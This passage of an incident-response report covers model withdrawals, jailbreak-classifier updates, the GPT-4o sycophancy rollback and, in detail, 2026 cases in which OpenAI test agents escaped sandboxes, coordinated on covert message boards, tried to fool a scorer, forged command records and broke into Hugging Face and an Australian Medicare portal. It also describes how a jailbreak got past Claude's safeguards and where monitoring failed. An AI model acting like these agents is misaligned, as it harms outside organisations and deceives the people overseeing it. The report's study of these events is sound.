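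They propose agreeing on fallbacks beforehand. A hospital or a power company might keep its access while others lose theirs, return to an older model, switch to ordinary software, or hand the work to people. They also want these plans written into contracts, along with exceptions to any guarantee of continuous service, so that a developer isn't pressured to put a dangerous model back online. For some uses, they doubt a fallback is good enough and suggest limiting the model's role from the start.

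A backup model can be retired. In June 2026, Claude Marketplaces, a website for Claude users, reported that two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, would be retired on June 15, after which API calls to them would fail. A deployer that had named either as its backup would have needed to choose another.

### Building the response into the agent

All of the actions so far come from outside the agent. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tried to make the agent handle its own incidents. A developer writes rules in nearly plain English, each with a trigger (the tool whose use sets off the rule), a check (what counts as an incident) and a remedy (what to do about it).

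In one of their examples, a simulated household robot pours a mug of coffee over a working television. Pouring triggers a rule that makes the agent check its surroundings for liquid on electrical appliances. The agent then switches off the television, wipes up the coffee and abandons the original task. It also writes a new rule, and the system checks each later plan against that rule before the agent acts, blocking any plan that would lead to the same accident.

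Xiao and colleagues tested this on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, the household robot, and one that operates a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks and counted only the cases in which the agent caused an incident. The system detected 542 of 567 incidents with the code agent, all 143 with the robot and 44 of 47 with the browser agent. On average, it took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and 11 to 26 seconds to respond, compared with the five and a half days the retailer needed.

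When Xiao and colleagues removed the written remedies and let the agent work out its own repair, the robot's success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. The new rules also seemed to work. The researchers ran the code agent three times on the same sample of 100 risky tasks, letting it add rules as it went, and incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to zero. With the robot, they fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Because the tasks were repeated, the result shows that the agent can avoid repeating an accident, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can avoid new kinds of accident.

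Other results qualify the headline figures. In 18 of the code agent's 25 risk categories, there was no remedy to test, mostly because the damage was already done. An agent can delete an extra copy it made of a secret file, but it cannot take back one it has posted online. Because the check runs after the action, the system can only prevent this sort of harm from happening again. The researchers also wrote the main set of rules from the test collections' own descriptions of the risks, so the rules were tailored to the tests. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent, though it stayed at 96% for the robot.

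The checks slowed harmless tasks by about 40% with the browser agent and 44% with the robot. None of the 85 harmless tasks set off a false alarm, which is encouraging, but the browser agent finished only 8 of its 35. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, by the rule of thumb applied to the retailer's tests. That could mean many abandoned tasks for a company that runs thousands a day.

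The agent also judges its own behaviour. Xiao and colleagues accept that the system is only as reliable as the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person. This reliance on the agent is a more serious problem in a control incident, because the model that crossed the limits would have to recognise and correct its own violation. Ordinary software, such as the retailer's date check, works better for exact limits. AIR is more useful for conditions that are hard to put into code, such as whether an email comes from an untrustworthy sender.

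### Updating defences after an attack

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and improve the filters around it. This is the usual response to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested how well a defence could adapt after seeing only a few jailbreaks of each type. They had a language model generate many more like them and used the results to update the defence. The best of the five methods they compared retrained a classifier, a smaller model that screens incoming prompts. After one example of each type, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15.

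The approach is still in use, though the models and attacks of 2024 are out of date. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model on general release, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. The 99% figure doesn't cover variations on the technique, which were the harder half of Peng and colleagues' test.

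The extra false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. A wider margin is safer, but it also blocks legitimate requests from programmers every day.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

Two cases show how long correction takes in practice. In the first, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with them far too readily. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched the reactions for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27 that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which softened the behaviour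 quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

The episode lasted about five days, most of which went to detecting the problem. ChatGPT kept running throughout, and users went back to the model they had been using the week before. Few cases would be easier to correct, because the fault came from one update, OpenAI still had the old version, and it could make the change without asking customers to do anything. The change to the system prompt is worth copying, since it reduced the harm while the slower repair was under way.

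### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government forced the second withdrawal. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected organisations for defensive security work. On June 12, officials contacted the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both, according to an Axios report cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. Axios's source said the government had earlier approved Fable's release.

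Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order was formally a user restriction, the mildest of the five categories, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. IsDown (2026), an outage tracker, lists the suspension notice at 00:50 UTC (8:50 p.m. in Washington), about three and a half hours after the order. Access may have ended somewhat before or after that.

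Anthropic then had to reach the companies that resell its models. It asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). In Anthropic's own products, new sessions moved to another model, usually Opus 4.8, while software that requested Fable by name got error messages, as Claude Marketplaces reported. The web-hosting company Netlify posted a notice that requests to Fable through its service were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) dates that notice to 08:25 UTC on June 13, more than seven hours after Anthropic's own.

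Security teams had the most to lose from the ban, because some were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems and no other model was as good at this. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government asking it to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that the ban took the best models away from defenders and that no real risk justified it. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and 14.

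Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos for a set of American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary also confirmed the June 30 change. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after it was withdrawn. Withdrawing it had taken an evening, but restoring it required the new classifier, a review of the evidence with the government and Amazon, and an official decision.

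It is doubtful that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If so, an attacker lost very little when Fable went offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has given the public little evidence to weigh against it. When Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), officials had released neither the order nor their reasons for it.

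Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on added ability. A developer could use a scale like this to decide when a new filter is enough and when the model has to be taken offline, provided that somebody other than the developer checks the scores.

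The case also shows why it helps developers to know who their customers are. A developer with a verified customer list could have kept some customers online, and the government in effect created such a list two weeks later when it approved Mythos for named organisations. But O'Brien and colleagues had warned that people who use a model through another company's application are hard to identify. For a public product with hundreds of millions of users, checking everyone's nationality would also be a serious intrusion.

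O'Brien and colleagues were most worried about withdrawing a model that businesses depend on, which neither case tests. GPT-4o's update was a few days old when OpenAI reversed it, and Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few businesses had probably come to rely on either. Withdrawing a model after hospitals and banks had used it for a year would be much harder, and a nineteen-day gap could well do more damage than the original fault.

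### Models with open weights

Corrections of this kind work because users reach the model through the developer's servers. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, copy and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't block their access or shut down the copies. Filters don't help much because they usually run as separate software, which a user who has the weights can leave out. Retraining can also weaken the caution that the developer trained into the model. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions largely unenforceable. A summary in Tech Policy Press (2024) describes the ability to use such restrictions on open models as minimal or non-existent.

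The developer of an open model can still take down the official copy, warn known users and publish a corrected version, which careful deployers will adopt and malicious ones will ignore. Many people use open models through a hosting company instead of running them on their own computers, and that company can withdraw or filter the model for its customers. Providers of computing power can refuse to run it. A deployer can still revoke an agent's credentials, cut its network access and halt its queue, since none of these steps requires control of the weights.

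Other companies can also prepare for misuse of a leaked model. In an imagined case from O'Brien and colleagues, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use it to attack a second company's model. The leaked weights are never recovered, but the second company takes its own model offline, gets a copy of the leaked one and uses it to train better detection before restoring service.

One advantage of open weights for a deployer is that no developer or government can switch the model off overnight. A company running an open model on its own servers in June 2026 would have had no outage. But it would have had to find and fix any fault in the model on its own.

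Open models also limit what withdrawing a closed one can achieve. Anthropic says that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was among the models that could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report, and Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. Once an open model has an ability, withdrawing a closed model with the same ability mostly inconveniences its lawful users. The same is true of withdrawing a closed model after someone has stolen its weights. O'Brien and colleagues class that theft as irreversible and suggest that developers consider automatic responses to such threats, since a thief may have taken the weights before anyone reads the alert.

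## How did companies respond to the agent incidents of 2026?

The two best-documented agent incidents of 2026 began inside OpenAI, during the training and testing of models. Customers had no faulty product to report, and the incidents harmed outside organisations that had no part in the tests. Those organisations depended on OpenAI to notice what its agents had done and tell them. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to do so in one case, and almost twelve weeks in the other.

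### Early warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble back to the spring. OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to limit their access to the internet, and got any software they needed from a shared internal server. Some couldn't finish their tasks because they didn't have access to a necessary file. On May 12, one of these agents left a note on the server to ask whether any other agent had its file. Others found the note and left their own, using the server as an improvised message board.

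By May 26, agents had found a way through the server to the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not realise until 55 days later that its agents had attacked another company.

A clearer warning came a month later. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the server, and the next day a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They also found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

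The alarm worked and the diagnosis was largely right, but the staff misjudged what it meant. One likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, which OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. The staff may have thought the agents' attacks were a normal part of the test.

The agents continued until their traffic crashed the server late on July 4. A second investigation, on July 5, found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised and other signs that agents had taken control. OpenAI took the server offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 it had brought up a rebuilt server with tighter limits and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software.

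These steps were sensible, but they repaired the server without addressing the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating with each other. OpenAI's responders had identified the board just over a week earlier.

Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Despite the new limits, an agent reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. By that afternoon, agents had set up a new message board.

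### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the following week in detail. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

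OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. About 1,200 of them used the new board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could have completed. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents still tried to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. Dozens or hundreds of agents at a time then worked on ways to fool the scorer, many of them on assignments from a single agent that had become a coordinator. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents joined in even though they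 recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The repair of July 5 and 6 failed partly because the flaw in the server was only one route out, and agents with impossible tasks kept looking for others. Rebuilding the server also could not change what the models had learned in training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting around obstacles by unintended means, and that the main model in the attack had done so more often as one of its training runs went on.

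The board was not well hidden. METR's impression was that, apart from the messages themselves, less than 5% of the entries in that part of the server looked like ordinary use. Even a crude check on how agents were using the server might have exposed the board, but OpenAI did not act against it until after an alert on July 19.

### Two companies investigate the same intrusion

The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday, July 11. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of its computers. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday, July 13.

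*Security incident disclosure*, which Hugging Face published on July 16, describes the company's fast response to an intrusion. An AI system that sorts security alerts had connected several signals and flagged the attack. Staff fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company recognised the intruder as a system of autonomous agents, but did not know who was behind it or which model it used.

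Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The SANS questionnaire asks companies to plan for this situation. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It also changed its alarms so that a serious signal would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

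On July 17, after reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity after agents had begun to break into the company's own cloud systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another outside service. It contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to have the credentials changed. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that its own evidence included the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably looking at the same incident, and said so publicly on July 21.

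OpenAI was somewhat lucky. Its alarm went off because agents had attacked OpenAI itself, and those attacks played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face following up the server name.

Containment began quickly but took nine days to finish. In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 of the server's repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the test systems' network access. Stopping the models took longer. Staff reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down by July 23, but OpenAI halted training and use of the main one on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down another version that was still running. A complete inventory of the models would probably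 have shortened the process.

### Where the accounts of the intrusion differ

Some of the disagreements between accounts are minor. For example, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face under July 16, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.

The more important disagreement is about motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and The Decoder also reported that the goal was to steal test answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Keeping answers out of reach would remove much of the temptation if the agents were after answers, but it would not solve the problem if they were trying to defeat a check on their conduct, which is closer to deceiving an overseer. METR's account is more convincing because METR traced the attack back through the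 agents' messages and reasoning. However, it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents and expects that some of their errors remain.

The accounts also conflict on whether the agents managed to falsify records. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful forgeries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true only if the monitors' records differ from the transcripts METR received. Response teams rely on these logs to work out what happened, so they need to know which account is right.

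The length of the delay depends on the starting point. The Decoder put the time between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation at a week or more. The realisation came nine days after the attack on July 11, 23 days after the alert of June 27, and 55 days after the internal team's observation in May. The longer counts became possible only when OpenAI published its report. OpenAI deserves some credit for including facts that make it look worse.

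METR's review did not cover the events during training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or the planned fixes, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded them. OpenAI is therefore the only source for who knew what in May and June.

### The Medicare statistics portal

While the message boards were spreading, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it tried a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got in early on June 19, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

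Nobody noticed the breach until OpenAI reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, on a Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), drawing on reports in the Guardian, adds that Services Australia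 did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22.

The government could clearly have moved faster, but 83 of the 92 days between the breach and word reaching the prime minister's office had passed before OpenAI sent its email. (Some reports give 84 days because they count the breach by its American date and the email by its Australian one.) The choice of inbox probably added to the remaining delay, since a message there looks like any other tip about a software flaw.

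Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. He called both the timing and the manner of the notification unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, review other AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed a crime.

OpenAI apologised within days. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that the company should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI said the delay occurred because it wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report. It now accepts that it should have shared its early results. The explanation for the delay is weak, because the agency waited four weeks and then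 received a five-paragraph email.

OpenAI also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, where the company admitted that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The money may help Australia withstand future attacks, but it would not make OpenAI notice or report incidents sooner.

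### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

Anthropic's two cases, the mistaken visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, involved no break-in. Ordinary security monitoring, which checks for stolen passwords and strange network traffic, would have been unlikely to flag either case, because a model filling in a real web form looks much the same as one filling in a practice copy.

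The visa filings continued for several months, which suggests a failure to detect them. Most of the delay over the police tip also came before Anthropic noticed the problem, and it then told the department fairly promptly. Whether the delay came before or after Anthropic noticed hardly mattered to the police, because they had a false lead on file throughout.

### Comparing the delays

The table counts days from the first harmful act against an outside organisation. Some entries are ranges because some dates are known only to the month or part of a month.

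| Incident | Days until the developer recognised it | Further days until it told those affected | Days from first act to public disclosure | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 9 | 0 | 5 (by Hugging Face), 10 (by OpenAI) | Recognising significance; passing information on |
| Medicare statistics portal | 54 | 29 | About 97 | Detecting; notifying |
| Visa applications | Undated | Undated | About 120 to 185 | Detecting |
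| Philadelphia police tip | About 50 to 90 | Up to about 14 | Undated | Detecting |

OpenAI's main response to late detection is to have software read the reasoning that models write before they act. It had mostly used this monitoring on internal coding agents, and now aims to cover all work in which models can use tools. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its detection of these behaviours after studying the same incident. The Medicare breach would be a useful second test, as would a case involving a form that turns out to be real.

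Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This default might have changed the decision of June 27, but better detection would not have, because the staff already knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitor picking something up, so the whole process would take about an hour, and it is building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers. At Hugging Face, more than eleven hours passed between the first leak of internal settings and the first command that agents ran on its machines, so an hour would have been quick enough to pause the agents before that command.

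The 30-minute rule helps only with the alerts it covers. It applies to the new monitoring of models' reasoning, while the June 27 alert came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI says it is also writing severity levels for both kinds of signal, which will cover attempts to get around limits and unauthorised contact between agents, both of which had happened by June 27.

Failures to pass information on are harder to fix with software. A team saw the message board in May and responders identified it in June, but the leaders who approved the repair in July did not know the board existed. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to incidents that fit neither its security nor its safety categories. Its plan specifies which teams must take part in a response and who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. The plan will work only if the researcher who first sees something odd knows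 to report it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

The August plan also covers telling affected parties, but only "where appropriate" and with no deadline. By the time OpenAI published it, the company had already documented the Medicare breach and had not yet told Australia. (Whether any law obliged it to is a separate matter.)

Companies have tended to disclose incidents to the public in pieces, and sometimes after someone else had already reported them. Fortune (2026) noted in late July that Hugging Face had issued a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post and promised more. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its agents also used public wiki sites as message boards. OpenAI confirmed this after Reuters reported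 that a swarm of the agents had taken over a German wiki, and it agreed that such incidents called for more transparency.

Companies have an understandable reason to wait before warning others, because early findings are often wrong and a mistaken warning can cause alarm. But they can privately send the affected organisation a short, provisional notice, and the reply may be useful. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it did not yet know what its agents had done there, and it found out largely from Hugging Face's reply.

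## Why does the response workload grow with deployment?

In the incidents of 2026, a lot depended on how a few people judged a few warnings. An organisation that runs thousands of agents may get hundreds of warnings a day, and somebody has to decide which of them matter. Warnings increase as the organisation adds agents and gives each one more to do, so the staff who check them each have more work unless it hires more people.

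### Estimating the staff needed

Two short formulas give a rough estimate:

alerts per day = agents × tasks per agent per day × share of tasks flagged

analysts needed = alerts per day × handling time ÷ working time per analyst

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents that each do 50 tasks a day, and its monitors flag one task in 1,000. (All figures here are invented.) That makes 500 alerts a day. An analyst takes 20 minutes to triage an alert and has six working hours a day, enough for 18 alerts, so the company needs about 28 analysts at work each day. If the agents run all week and each analyst works five days out of seven, it has to employ about 39. With ten times as many agents, the company needs about 280 analysts at work each day.

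Very few of the alerts are real. If one task in 100,000 is a real incident and the monitors catch every one, there are five real incidents a day among the 500 alerts. An analyst would see a real incident about every five or six working days. The monitors wrongly flag fewer than one harmless task in 1,000, but there are so many harmless tasks that this still produces 99 false alarms for every real incident. To make half of the alerts real, the company would have to cut false alarms about a hundredfold without missing any incidents.

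The 20 minutes covers only deciding whether an alert is real, and investigating a real incident takes far longer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intruding agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over one weekend. If each of the invented company's five daily incidents needs 20 hours of work, the company needs about 44 analysts instead of 28, and they spend more than a third of their time on one alert in a hundred.

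The workload can grow more slowly than the number of agents, because newer models may make fewer mistakes and correcting a fault in a shared model can remove one type of alert from every agent that uses it. But the workload falls only if these gains outpace deployment. If the number of agents triples in a year while the share of tasks flagged halves, alerts still rise by half. Companies also tend to give more work to agents they trust. A refund agent that does the same job every day may well need less attention after a few months, but a company that keeps finding new jobs for its agents probably won't see its total response workload fall.

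### Why delays rise sharply near full load

The company's 28 analysts can handle 504 alerts a day, barely more than the 500 that arrive. Alerts don't arrive at even intervals. When several come at once, the later ones have to wait, and a team with almost no spare capacity takes a long time to catch up.

In the simplest queue, a single analyst handles alerts in order, the alerts arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies at random around an average. If *u* is the share of the analyst's capacity in use, there are on average *u*/(1 − *u*) alerts ahead of a new one, so its average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average handling time.

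| Share of capacity in use | Average wait in handling times | Average wait at 20 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 3 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 33 hours |

When alerts rise from 80% to 95% of capacity, an increase of only 19%, they wait almost five times as long, and harm continues while they wait. A refund agent that loses $1,000 an hour would cost the retailer about $1,300 during the wait at 80% of capacity and about $6,300 at 95%.

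A team with a shared queue does better, because an alert waits only when every analyst is busy. Waits still become long near full load, however. If the agents work around the clock, 28 analysts with six hours a day each can keep seven on duty at any time. Those seven would be busy more than 99% of the time, and the average wait would eventually settle at nearly six hours. Keeping an eighth analyst on duty would cut the average wait to about 12 minutes. That takes four more people, so a company that wants quick responses needs at least 32 analysts.

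Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. With ten times as many agents and 280 analysts, the average wait would be only about half an hour, even though the analysts would be just as busy as the original 28.

An organisation's response capacity is the number of incidents it can handle in a given time without a growing backlog. When alerts exceed that capacity, the wait keeps getting longer. If the company adds 10% more agents without hiring anyone, it gets 550 alerts a day and can handle 504, so it exceeds its capacity by less than 10%. After 30 days, 1,380 alerts are waiting, almost three days' work for the whole team.

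### When many systems fail at once

These estimates assume that each alert has its own cause. The daily total then stays close to 500, typically varying by about 22 (the standard deviation, which is the square root of 500). A day with more than 570 alerts would occur only about once every three years, and a company could plan for it.

Correlated failures can produce far more alerts in a day than a team can handle. Suppose a faulty model update raises the share of tasks flagged tenfold for one day, so the company gets 5,000 alerts instead of the usual 500. A team of 32 can handle 576 a day, which leaves time for only 76 alerts from the backlog on each later day, and clearing it would take about two months. In practice, analysts would probably notice that the alerts looked alike and close most of them together. Until they did, any unrelated incident from that day would be stuck in the same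 queue.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, affected as many as 130,000 customers, and videos showed robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before going ahead, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). When they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals one Saturday, a concentrated spike in these requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to congestion in some cases. Waymo eventually paused service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

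Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Each request for help at a dark junction was reasonable, but the procedure failed because so many cars sent requests at once. The company said it was changing the procedure to suit the current size of its fleet.

The delays probably created more work. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars before the rest could move. The analysis adds that this is difficult when a company treats each car as independent. The queue formula makes a similar assumption, because it treats the rate of new requests as fixed however long the queue gets. If waiting cars block other cars, which then need help too, a longer queue leads to more requests.

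It is unclear how much the backlog contributed to the gridlock. Waymo mainly blames the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights, and gives no figures for the requests or waiting times. Still, the shared cause was entirely outside the cars. Software agents can face the same kind of event. If a large payment provider goes down, thousands of refund agents will hit the same error within minutes, whichever models they use.

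### New uses, interactions and rare events

An average flag rate also hides differences between kinds of work. Suppose the invented company moves a tenth of its agents to a new job, where the monitors flag one task in 100 because the company has not yet adjusted the agents or the monitors to it. Those 1,000 agents produce 500 alerts a day, and the other 9,000 produce 450. The total has nearly doubled, though the company has added no agents. The new alerts will probably also take longer to handle, since the analysts have not seen similar ones before.

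Interactions between agents can make the workload grow faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from 10,000 agents to 100,000 increases the number of pairs about a hundredfold, from 50 million to 5 billion. Most of these pairs will never interact, so the workload grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. But agents that share a server, an inbox or a database can pass on errors and instructions, as OpenAI's agents did on their message boards. An analyst then has to work out what happened between the agents as well as what each one did.

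Events too rare to show up in testing become routine in a large deployment. The company's agents do 500,000 tasks a day, so a fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks appears about every 20 days. With ten times as many agents, it appears every two days. Even if a developer runs 100,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could be as high as three in 100,000 by the rule of thumb from the retailer's tests, which would mean 15 failures a day for this company.

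### How many agents are in use

There is no reliable count of working agents, but several figures suggest that the invented company's 10,000 is modest. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of agent tools had been deployed and downloaded by early 2026. About half of the downloaded agents were meant to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's system for agents, Muse, quickly passed four million users after its release in September 2026.

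Neither figure measures the number of tasks, because someone may download a tool and never run it, while a single user may run several agents at once. But if each of Muse's four million users gave it one task a day, the hypothetical flag rate of one in 1,000 would produce 4,000 alerts a day, enough work for more than 220 analysts.

Agents also do a growing share of the work inside AI companies. By September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. At that ratio, the researchers couldn't check everything the agents did even if they did nothing else.

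### What the incident counts measure

Public counts of AI incidents are rising, but they are a poor guide to how fast the workload is growing. The AI Incident Database collects cases from media reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 new incidents for May to July 2026. Atherton had earlier listed 108 for November to January and 109 for February to April, but many of the 109 came from searches for older cases that the database had missed.

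The increase of about a third between the last two periods partly reflects what the database's staff chose to research. The May to July batch includes at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, because reports of AI-generated media around an election there led Atherton to search earlier local coverage. Some incidents in the batch date from 2023 or earlier. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

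Most of the cases also differ in kind from those in the workload estimate. Of the 148 cases, 27 involve scams and impersonation, 25 involve political influence operations, and only 11 involve agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. A company's own response team would never see most of these scams, and most of its internal alerts would not appear in the database.

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. The true number is probably higher because the database relies on public media reports, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

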